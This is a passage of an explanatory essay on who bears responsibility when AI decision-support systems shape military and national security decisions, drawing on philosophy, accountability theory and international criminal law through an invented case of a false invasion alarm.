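# Who is responsible when AI shapes national security decisions: the official, the institution or the algorithm

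## How AI enters decisions about war and security, and what responsibility means

Artificial intelligence (AI) decision-support systems analyse information and offer assessments, rankings or recommendations to the people who make the final decision. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them to sort satellite images and intercepted messages, identify threats and compare possible responses. *Stop Saying “AI”* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how a given input led to a given output.

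AI systems that inform decisions about war and security attract less notice than weapons that select and attack targets on their own, because a person still decides. But before a minister or general considers a question, software may already have determined which facts they see, which options look reasonable and how likely each outcome appears. If the decision goes badly, people disagree about who is responsible. Some blame the official who decided, others the institution that deployed the system, and others the algorithm or the company that built it. Some hold that no one is fully responsible, and others that many people share the responsibility. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about ethics, but much of it arises because "responsible" has several meanings.

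### Where AI meets the use of force

In *Computer says, “war”* (January 2026), the international politics scholar Toni Erskine and the security scholar Steven Miller describe two ways existing AI could affect whether a state goes to war. In automated self-defence, a state delegates its response to a machine in advance. Software might answer a cyber attack by itself, or underwater drones from two navies might react to each other until they are in a fight that neither government chose. In decision support, software supplies predictions or recommendations, and humans make the final decision. Framing here means settling what a decision-maker sees, in what order and with what left out. It is mainly a problem for decision support, because in automated self-defence no human decides on the response when it happens.

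Erskine and Miller also distinguish targeting from the resort to force. Targeting means choosing whom or what to strike in a war already under way, and international humanitarian law governs it. A resort-to-force decision is a state's choice of whether and when to begin using military force, which the United Nations Charter prohibits with a few exceptions. Diplomats have worked almost entirely on targeting and weapons. The non-binding political declaration on military AI that 51 states signed in November 2023 treats military AI as a matter of weapon systems. A "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024, also non-binding, goes a little further by mentioning miscalculation and the Charter.

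Evidence of actual use is also uneven, but it is strong for targeting. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (2026), Branka Marijan of the Canadian think tank CIGI reports strong indications of AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, in which about 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours. She also cites an investigation by *The Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of an airstrike for which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

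Little is documented about AI's use in decisions to start a war, and Erskine and Miller concede that their forecast of direct use is partly speculative. They can point to reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested tools for anticipating an adversary's aggression, and that contractors built one with US special forces to predict Taliban attacks. They can also point to the agreements that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made in late 2024 to bring their models to US defence or intelligence users through defence-industry partners, and to the US Department of War's launch in December 2025 of GenAI.mil, an AI platform with a version of Google's Gemini on it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), a review of the field by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, found few details about uses at the strategic level, where leaders weigh threats and war aims. Outsiders cannot tell how much of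 this is because such uses are rare and how much is because they are secret.

The indirect route, in which AI can affect whether a war starts without recommending one, is better established, because intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse the material leaders rely on. Nadibaidze and colleagues report the idea of a "cascading effect", in which software for a modest task, such as moving troops or processing images, shapes later decisions about force.

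Erskine and Miller group the dangers under four "complications". First, AI displaces human judgment, so an adversary who expects human caution may misread what it sees. Second, people defer to machines, a tendency known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes severe cases as favouring the machine's recommendation despite contradictory evidence. Third, the software's workings are opaque, which makes a decision hard to justify to citizens or other states. Fourth, the software changes the organisations that use it, including their chains of command.

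### From raw data to the cabinet table

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know whether a neighbouring army is preparing to attack. Its assessment passes through several stages before reaching a minister, and a technical choice at any stage can become part of the political decision.

AI's influence on a decision begins with what the agency collects. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, according to Wood and colleagues. These sources favour things that give off a signal, such as tanks, over things that don't, such as a neighbouring general's private doubts. Software then narrows the material further. In 2017 the Pentagon set out, through Project Maven, to have algorithms search video from US drones over the Middle East, which by 2019 had gathered more than 4 million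 hours of it, more than analysts could watch. The US agency that now helps to run Maven says part of the system's job is to direct analysts to "abnormal or significant activity", so whoever defines "abnormal" also decides which footage people see.

A learning system needs labelled examples to recognise objects or events. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people labelled, catalogued and curated the data for Maven. Each label is a human judgment that the model then applies at scale. A model trained on many pictures of invasions and few of large military exercises has little basis for telling the two apart. An enemy may also tamper with the data. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks names both poor training and deliberate poisoning as sources of mistaken decisions to resort to force, in a brief for Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*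 (2025).

The system then turns patterns into scores and ranks. The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme reportedly searched records from Pakistan's mobile phone network for patterns of travel and contact, and scored each person as a possible courier for terrorist groups. Officials used such scores as one basis for drone strikes, though probably never the only one. A score is convenient because it leaves out the reasons behind it. It also determines which cases busy people review first, and they do not review cases below some threshold at all. MetaConstellation's users can write their own rules for when it sends an alert, so the customer as well as the manufacturer decides how many false alarms to accept for each real threat caught.

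Stated confidence is easier to misread than a ranking because it looks like plain fact. For example, a system might flag 90% of real invasion preparations and correctly pass over 90% of harmless troop movements. If 20 of every 1,000 large movements near a border precede an invasion, the system would flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, would be genuine. One official could truthfully tell a minister that the system is right 90% of the time, and another that more than five alarms in six are false. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between a system's overall accuracy and the reliability of its alarms is real, and it is wider for rarer events such as invasions.

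Some systems also propose courses of action and mark one as best. That option becomes the default, and an official may have to explain rejecting it but not following it. An option missing from the list, such as telephoning the neighbouring country's defence minister, will be considered only if somebody in the room thinks of it. Wording also affects decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that tests language models on military decisions, notes that in many psychological experiments, emphasising possible gains or losses swayed people's choices. Companies now advertise language models that draft the briefings.

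A person or a machine has to decide what to cut from a short briefing, and doubts and minority views are easy to cut because they complicate the message. Large bureaucracies make this worse. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller expect several to build their own AI systems. In a crisis, a president might then receive competing machine assessments, or a merged one that includes little beyond what they all agree on.

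Human staff have always selected, ranked and omitted information, sometimes to please their superiors. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, argues that software that prioritises options could even help by relieving tired commanders and sharpening their reasoning. But a minister can ask a staff officer why a paragraph is missing and expect an answer, whereas a learned model may not produce reasons that anyone can check. Marijan also warns that AI recommendations can arrive faster than people can question them, which leaves human judgment "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Nadibaidze and colleagues are therefore wary of the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, which is in dispute.

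### An invented case: the exercise taken for an invasion

The following case is invented, and no real government or company stands behind it.

A defence ministry buys an AI warning system and chooses its data sources and the level at which it raises an alarm. Months later, the system flags a neighbour's troop movement as the start of an invasion. It also produces the minister's briefing note, which omits a ministry analyst's disagreement with the assessment. The minister reads in the note that the system is right 90% of the time and orders a pre-emptive strike, but the troop movement turns out to have been an exercise.

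No one in the story lies or wants an unjust war. Each of the five answers about responsibility has some support in the story. The minister gave the order, the ministry chose the settings, the system produced the false alarm and the incomplete note, and the analyst, the engineers and the officials who passed the note along all played some part.

### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies four of them to AI: causal, role, moral and liability.

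A person or thing is causally responsible for an event if it was a cause of it, even if it was not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the invented case, the movement, the ministry's settings, the alarm, the note and the minister's order might together suffice for the strike. Without the alarm, the rest would not suffice, so the alarm was a cause. The order and the neighbour's decision to hold an exercise were also causes by this test. Since machines and blameless people can be causally responsible, showing that an algorithm caused a strike does not by itself show that anyone deserves blame.

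Role responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position. The ministry's engineers may have had the task of testing the system against past exercises, and the minister has a legal and moral duty not to attack without good grounds. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but no duties. They add that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a role that fails is a driver whom a carmaker expects to take over instantly from a self-driving car. A rule that the minister must "verify" every alarm within minutes could fail in the same way, by assigning a responsibility that nobody could carry out.

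A person is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually say this requires control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard notion of control, which is that the person could have done otherwise. The minister could have refused to give the order, but had no such control over what the note left out.

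Knowledge is harder to judge. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), a separate entry in the encyclopedia, lists four things a blameworthy person must, at least at first sight, be aware of: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The minister knew that the order meant a strike, and presumably that people would die, but believed it would stop an invasion and did not know it was an attack on soldiers on exercise. A machine that frames a decision affects a person's awareness of all four things, and of alternatives most directly, because people rarely weigh an option they have not noticed.

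Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse people who are at fault for being ignorant. In the encyclopedia's example, a gym employee throws away the instructions without reading them, then presses what he thinks is a light switch. The switch starts a treadmill and injures a woman standing on it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act". In the ministry, it might be a failure to ask how often exercises set off the alarm, or whether any analyst disagreed.

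Philosophers disagree about how far back to look. Some argue that a person is to blame for the earlier lapse only if they knew at the time that it was wrong. If they did not, we must look for a still earlier lapse, and we may never find one that the person knew was wrong. Much everyday blame would then be mistaken. Others reply that it is enough if the person could have known, because otherwise people could escape blame by not thinking about what they do. The dispute matters a good deal for officials who rely on AI, since most of them will be able to say truthfully that they did not know.

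Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation, and it can exist without moral fault. Deeks argues that a state that mistakenly resorted to force because of AI would probably commit a wrong under international law, unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or another recognised excuse applied. The state would then be liable to the state it attacked, whether or not the minister was morally at fault. Writers disagree about how closely the senses of responsibility are related. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability, while *What's my role?* (2024) allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, such as an employer may bear for an employee.

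*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of civilian harm by teams of humans and machines, uses another sense of responsibility. "Virtue responsibility", an idea it borrows from a declaration by AI ethicists, means how trustworthy a person or organisation is. A very trustworthy ministry may still launch the wrong strike.

### Accountability, and why blame is not enough

Unlike these senses of responsibility, accountability cannot apply to someone whom nobody ever questions. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be one official or a whole agency. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist.

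Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. A ministry that publishes a document on its responsible use of AI may be transparent, but publishing doesn't make it answer to anyone in particular. A committee that hears testimony but can't act on it isn't holding anyone to account either, because Bovens requires that consequences be possible. They don't have to be imposed, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Accountability also looks backwards, so it doesn't include consulting the public before buying a warning system, however sensible that is. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the sense in which people praise a government for being open and fair. Assessing the virtue means looking at how officials behave, while assessing the mechanism means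 looking at whether anyone can make them answer for their conduct.

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. After the invented strike, these might be parliament, a court, an inspector general, an engineers' disciplinary body and groups speaking for the victims. They would ask different questions and could reach different verdicts, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Forums also face the reverse problem, of many hands, because outsiders can seldom work out who contributed what to a decision that many people handled. A forum can respond by treating the organisation as a single actor, holding the person at the top answerable for everything below, holding every member answerable for the whole, or judging each individual on their own contribution. Bovens finds the last fairest, but it is also the most laborious and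 requires the forum to know who did what.

Bovens gives three main reasons for a democracy to want accountability beyond simply blaming the guilty. First, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and each needs a way to find out how the next has used it. Second, institutions that can demand answers restrain an executive that would otherwise gather power. Third, officials who expect to explain themselves have a reason to learn from mistakes. He adds that accountability indirectly builds public confidence in government and provides catharsis after a disaster, when victims can speak and those involved must respond.

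Blaming someone achieves little of this by itself. If the minister in the invented case resigns on the day the truth comes out, the public has someone to blame, perhaps rightly. But parliament may still not know that an analyst disagreed, that the note left out the dissent, or what the 90% measured, and the next minister inherits the same system with the same settings. Even if a careful inquiry finds nobody at fault, citizens are still owed an explanation of why their country attacked its neighbour. Bovens warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies, which is a serious worry when a real invasion may leave only hours to respond. This risk affects how a forum should work much more than whether there should be one.

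Accountability for war depends on records. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, could re-examine the government's original case for war. Erskine and Miller summarise the political scientist Sarah Logan's argument that when bureaucracies deliberate about force, they leave documents, such as records of meetings, that people can later appeal to. An AI system may replace the record of an argument with a ranking or a probability. Insiders may not understand the system's judgment, and state secrecy hides it from outsiders. Deeks calls this combination the double black box.

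## The view that the official who decides is responsible

On this view, the minister in the invented case is responsible for the strike because the minister ordered it. The false alarm and the incomplete note help explain the order and may soften the blame, but the minister remains responsible. Armed forces find this view natural because they already hold commanders answerable for what happens under their command. Rival governments also accept it, at least in words. Filler's 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, from the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute, cites a Chinese paper for UN weapons talks which affirms that humans must stay responsible for military uses of AI.

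### Relying on a machine is a decision too

Leaders have never been able to check most of what their advisers tell them. A president can't read every intercepted message or count the tanks in every satellite photograph. When a leader starts a war on bad advice, people usually still hold the leader at least partly responsible. They ask whether the leader had good reason to trust the advice, and what the leader did to find out. Relying on advice is an act that a leader can do well or badly, even when the advice comes from software.

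This argument avoids much of the problem of ignorance. The minister did not know that the troop movement was an exercise, but did know that the warning came from a machine and that people would die if it was wrong. If the minister was at fault for not asking how far to trust the warning, that failure was a benighting act, and the resulting ignorance is no excuse. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire based on an unverified report.

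Toni Erskine explains why leaders may nevertheless feel that the decision was not theirs. She warns of "misplaced responsibility", in which leaders come to think that a machine has taken over the judgment and, with it, the duty of restraint. As Filler reports her view, a leader who treats the machine's output as the final word has abdicated rather than delegated. A leader who delegates a task still answers for it. Filler adds that a confident prediction of attack can make a strike feel "technologically compelled rather than morally chosen", although the leader has the same authority to refuse as before. A related danger, "predicted permissibility", arises because a single probability hides the many ways events could go and can turn the question of whether a war is justified into one of managing a risk.

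The comparison with human advisers is imperfect because an analyst who misleads a minister takes on some of the blame, and software cannot. Either the official takes on that share as well, or no one does. Filler takes the first position and holds that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology.

This position rests on the idea of a non-delegable duty. Someone who owes such a duty may have others do the work, but has still failed in the duty if they do it badly. In English law, for example, an employer who hires a competent manager to keep a factory safe still owes the workers a safe factory. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US nuclear navy, told Congress in 1961 that responsibility stays with a person who delegates it. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes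 a collision. Under US Navy Regulations she is still responsible, and the navy may relieve her of command, because her job included building a crew that could sail safely without her. By the same reasoning, a minister does not have to be present when engineers set the alarm level, but does have to run a ministry in which someone competent checks it.

The naval example supports only a narrow conclusion, because the navy can remove a captain from command as a consequence of the role, without showing that the captain deserves moral blame, let alone prison. Similarly, a non-delegable duty is a strong reason for the minister to answer to parliament and perhaps to resign. Whether the minister is also to blame depends on what the minister could control and should have known.

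Filler also separates traceability from accountability. Traceability is the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, using logs and records of its data, while accountability requires a person who must answer for the result. Filler thinks AI could improve traceability, because people under stress rarely record which options they rejected and software can do so automatically. The audit trail would then be evidence for questioning the commander, not an excuse. Filler is more hopeful than Sarah Logan, who worries that rankings will replace the record of an argument. Filler's point holds for a system's inputs and outputs, but a log may not show why a learned model turned one into the other. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum, so a log and a named commander are not enough.

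If officials can't hand over the duty, they need to know enough to carry it out. Filler calls this "epistemic competence": knowing where a system's training data are sparse, how it fails and under what conditions it is reliable. A commander who can't explain these things has not, in Filler's view, earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. The invented minister would fail this test. Most real ministers might fail it too, because invasions are rare and a system that predicts them has little track record to study. Filler accepts that nobody should therefore use a system they can't reliably understand in its setting, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be better. But he also holds officials responsible for deciding not to use AI. He argues that a commander who keeps to a more predictable human process, when a less proven but more precise and tightly constrained AI system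 could have spared civilians, has accepted avoidable harm.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The criminal case against a misled official is much weaker than the moral one. Three provisions of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, might apply. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so lawyers have to work from the treaty's text.

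Under Article 30, unless another rule applies, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They must have meant to do what they did, and either meant to cause the result or been aware that it would follow "in the ordinary course of events". If a commander orders an attack on a school because a system listed it as a barracks, the commander intends to attack a barracks and so lacks the intent to attack civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime, even if the mistake was unreasonable. A careless official who sincerely believed the system therefore has a good defence.

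Article 30 fits better when officials know that a system is often wrong. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses reports about Lavender, a system that Israel's military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of hitting people it had no right to attack, and that individuals could be criminally responsible if this amounted to war crimes. A defence lawyer would reply that the commander did not know which targets were mistakes, and so never knowingly ordered an attack on a civilian. Bo notes that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, which would make this defence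 harder to beat. She expects the law to shift towards asking whether the user could foresee and understand the risk.

**Command responsibility (Article 28).** Superiors can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. A military commander is responsible if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes or report them for investigation. An official's failure to ask about a system's error rate does not by itself meet the "should have known" test, because the test concerns crimes by subordinates, and software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the analysts and pilots were also honestly mistaken, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

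The Statute is also more lenient towards civilian superiors, who would usually include ministers. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and if the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. A minister whose briefing left out the warning signs did not consciously disregard them. Article 28 would cover a commander who learned that staff were approving people they knew to be civilians because the software had listed them, and who let the staff continue. Bo expects prosecutors to turn increasingly to omissions of this general kind, such as failures to supervise, because supervision is the job left to humans when AI is used.

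**The crime of aggression (Article 8 bis).** This article, which states added in 2010, comes closest to the invented case because it concerns one state's use of force against another. It covers planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression that is a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. Bombing another state's territory can be such an act, with or without a declaration of war. Only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime, and Article 25 applies the same limit to those who assist. This excludes the analyst and the engineers but not the minister, whose office gives no immunity. Article 8 bis is fully consistent with the view that the official is the person the law should pursue.

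It fits less well on the required state of mind. Article 8 bis has no mental element of its own, so the general requirement of intent and knowledge appears to apply. The minister thought an invasion was under way and might argue that a strike would then have been lawful self-defence. A single mistaken strike might also not be grave enough to count as a manifest violation.

The minister's legal protection would depend largely on what the minister believed. If the minister thought that tanks were crossing the border that night, the mistake was one of fact. If the system had instead forecast an 80% chance of invasion within a year, a strike would be hard to justify even if the forecast was sound, because the Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and those who read it more broadly generally have imminent attacks in mind. A minister who thought the strike was lawful would then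 be mistaken about the law, and under Article 32 a mistake about whether conduct is criminal is usually no excuse. A leader may therefore have more legal protection after acting on a false report of an attack than after acting on an accurate forecast of one.

In any case, the Court can't in practice try most leaders of the countries with the largest armed forces for aggression. It can try nationals of a non-member state for that crime only if the UN Security Council refers the situation to it. The United States, Russia and China are not members, and each can veto a referral. Member states can also opt out by filing a declaration.

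Bo thinks the difficulty comes from how criminal law assigns responsibility, not just from the wording of the articles. Criminal law looks for one person's act, state of mind and contribution to the harm, but errors in AI-assisted targeting come from people and machines influencing each other. Programmers and data labellers shape what a system produces, and its output shapes what the user believes. Some human mistakes are "forced errors", which earlier faults in the system made inevitable. This makes each part of a criminal case harder to prove. It may be unclear who launched an attack. The harm may come long after a programmer's mistake and far from it, so the case against the programmer depends on what they could have foreseen. If nobody can explain the model's output, a court may be unable to establish causation.

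Bo was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who points out that the law already excuses a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank. For Heller, autonomous weapons create a worrying gap only if they leave more harm unpunished than human soldiers do. Bo answers that what is called a "mistake" is often a failure of a whole system, and that past impunity is a poor standard for new technology. She warns that courts might wrongly blame operators, but she does not conclude that the most senior officer should always answer for the result, and she is sceptical of those who treat the commander's responsibility as a complete solution. She would first establish who had control over what, which puts her at odds with Filler, for whom responsibility follows authority.

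### Accepting responsibility in advance

Officials who can't foresee what a machine will do could perhaps still agree beforehand to be responsible for it. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed this for autonomous weapons in 2022, calling it a "moral gambit", and Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, sets out their proposal and replies to it. Designers, developers and the people who deploy a weapon would accept moral responsibility for what they intend it to do and for effects that nobody could predict. They would do so voluntarily, as individuals and not as representatives of an organisation, knowing that the weapon may do something unexpected. To make the choice an informed one, the institution has to buy systems that people can interpret, assess how predictable they are, weigh risks against benefits, and arrange audits and remedies.

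A person who signs a form still can't foresee every outcome, so the proposal changes what they are responsible for. They may not deserve blame for failing to predict a particular disaster, but they knowingly took a chance on a machine and agreed to accept responsibility for the result. This makes explicit a point that the argument about advisers only implied, that relying on something is a choice. A minister might accept this responsibility when a warning system enters service, long before any crisis.

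Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones the person is gambling with other people's lives. Their limit does not automatically extend to decisions about war, because the minister, unlike the user of an autonomous weapon, still decides whether anyone gets killed. But the soldiers on exercise never agreed to the minister's gamble either, and the minister's willingness to take the blame does not help them.

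Chomanski replies that the proposal could fail in two opposite ways. One is that armed forces might not hold anyone to the responsibility they had accepted. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike and later called it a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders then recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski traces such outcomes to incentives. He cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which found that the US military justice system relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders decide whether cases went to trial, even where their own judgment might be in question. Both examples suggest that a signed acceptance of responsibility would have little effect without an independent body to enforce it, though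 they concern only one country's forces and not autonomous weapons.

If enforcement did work, officials might become too cautious. Chomanski compares them to drug regulators, whom the public blames for approving a dangerous medicine but seldom for delaying a useful one. Henry Miller, who led the US review of the first genetically engineered insulin, was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but refused to sign, fearing how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. An official who would take the blame for a machine's mistakes might likewise decide not to use it even when it could save lives.

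This second worry is weaker for decisions to start a war, because the Charter already makes restraint the rule. Amoroso and colleagues argue that blame can also make operators reluctant to override a system, because they will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong but can blame the AI if they follow its bad advice. So whether fear of blame makes officials avoid a system or obey it probably depends on which choice they expect to have to justify.

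### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to holding the official responsible is that it may punish someone merely for being closest to a system when it failed. Elish (2019) named *Moral Crumple Zones* after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

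Her cases come from civilian life. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and its other readings were misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They responded wrongly, and the plane crashed within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although the manufacturer knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly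 responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

Elish thinks some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer's software was blamed. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and months of inquiry had already established where the fault lay by the time the accidents became widely known. Operators are more likely to be blamed when a failure becomes public immediately and they had some power to act but too little information to use it well. A mistaken air strike fits that description closely, because the damage is visible within hours while the records that would explain it stay secret for years.

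Defenders of the official's responsibility can accept all this and reply that a minister has more control than an airline pilot. The pilots of Flight 447 did not choose the sensors, design the cockpit or write the training programme. A minister can demand to hear dissenting views, order tests, change the alarm level or refuse to buy the system, and a head of government can also decide against a strike. In a ministry, the person most like Elish's operator is the duty officer who forwarded the alarm. Filler makes a similar point about "moral car washing", in which senior leaders plead ignorance or lack of control and accountability falls on the people below them. Elish's argument is therefore at least as much a warning against letting ministers off as against blaming them. It supports holding people responsible in proportion to their actual control, which often increases with rank.

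The reply is weaker when the official has no time to use that authority. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI in early-warning systems hope that faster detection would give leaders longer to think, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking the machine's answer could use up the time saved. A president with a few minutes, one screen and no way to verify what it shows is in much the same position as the pilots, whatever powers the constitution gives the president.

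Filler answers that when people can't intervene in the moment, responsibility moves to those who tested the system, set its limits and authorised its use. This works well if the official who authorised the system also gives the order, but warning systems can stay in service for decades and ministers often last a year or two. The minister who gives the order may have inherited the system from a predecessor, who approved it on the advice of a procurement board that has since dissolved, leaving the ministry as the only party involved throughout.

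## The view that the deploying institution is responsible

A ministry keeps its files, budget and legal duties when its ministers and boards change. On the institutional view, the ministry in the invented case, or the state it belongs to, is therefore the right party to hold responsible for the strike.

Some philosophers who hold this view argue that an organisation is itself an agent that can deserve blame, beyond any blame its members deserve. A weaker version of the view is that an organisation should bear certain duties and burdens whether or not it deserves blame. Legal responsibility under international law depends only on the weaker version, so a state can be legally responsible even if the stronger one is false.

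### Organisations as agents

The American philosopher Peter French made an early case that an institution can itself be morally responsible in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) and *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He contrasted corporations with mere collections of people, such as a crowd at a bus stop. Blaming the crowd is shorthand for blaming the people in it. A corporation has what French called an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and their powers, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's own. People who follow these rules can act for the corporation's reasons instead of their own. For example, a procurement officer may approve a warning system because ministry policy calls for faster alerts, even though she privately thinks it is a waste of money.

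French's critics replied that a corporation "intends" things only in a sense so loose that it would also cover a chess computer. If a structure for producing decisions were enough for moral agency, the hypothetical warning system might qualify along with the ministry. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has a picture of the world and acts on it to achieve its goals. To be fit to be blamed, they argue, an agent must also face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options morally, and control which one it takes. A ministry can meet these conditions through its lawyers, its written rules and a procedure that lets an objection stop a plan. The warning system classifies troop movements and writes notes, but it has no way to judge whether a strike would be right.

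Toni Erskine brought this idea into the study of world politics well before her work on AI. In a 2001 article on "institutional moral agents", she argued that an organisation counts as one only if it has an identity that does not depend on its current members, a structure for making decisions, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states meet these conditions, but a vague "international community" does not, because it has no procedure for making decisions. Erskine also argued that a body can have only those duties it is able to carry out, so less can be expected of states whose governments barely function. Lacking the staff to test modern AI would not excuse a ministry much, because it could still carry out the duty not to rely on a system it cannot test.

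### The discursive dilemma

A group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. List and Pettit use this possibility to argue that a group's judgments are not just its members' judgments added up. Suppose three officials vote under a rule that their government may use force only if an attack is imminent and nothing else would stop it.

| | An attack is imminent | Force is necessary | So force is justified |
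|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each official's views are consistent. If the committee votes directly on the conclusion, it rejects force by two to one. If it votes on each premise and then applies the rule, it approves force, although only Official A thinks force is justified. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, building on legal scholars' work on courts with several judges.

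List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, when questions are linked in this way, no voting procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent individual views, count every member equally, settle each question by the same method from the votes on that question alone, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. To be consistent, a committee therefore has to let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. It might vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, or take a trial vote and reopen a question when the answers conflict. Either way, the consistency comes from the committee's procedure and not from any majority's opinion.

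This is good evidence that a committee can hold a view of its own, but weaker evidence about who is to blame. Officials B and C can truthfully say they thought force was unjustified. But they also knew the procedure, and each could have warned the others where the votes were leading, so they share the blame for the result if they stayed silent.

Now suppose the ministry relies on the warning system to determine whether an attack is imminent, and asks the officials only whether force is necessary. When the system raises an alarm, their two-to-one vote leads to a strike, even if all three privately think that no attack is coming. The government could then go to war on a premise that none of them accepted, whereas in the original vote two officials believed each premise.

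French's account still attributes this premise to the ministry, because the ministry's rules make the alarm count as its own finding. List and Pettit's conditions give some reason to doubt that the ministry is fit to be blamed, because it loses part of the capacity for judgment they require if nobody may reopen the finding when other evidence contradicts it. But the ministry chose to give up that capacity, much as the gym employee threw away the instructions, so it is at least responsible for adopting the rule.

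Most ministries would probably let the officials see the alarm before they vote on both questions. This keeps human judgment in the procedure, but the votes may no longer be independent. If three officials are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but if all three adopt the output of a system that is right 80% of the time, the majority will be no more accurate than the system. The minutes would record three votes in both cases. Experiments would have to test whether officials follow machines this closely, but the institution decides whether they form a view before or after they see the alarm.

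### Choices that only the institution can make

The ministry chose the system, its data and its alarm level. It also decided how many analysts would check alarms, how they would be trained, and how many minutes they would have before the note went to the minister. An analyst can work carefully within these limits but usually cannot change them.

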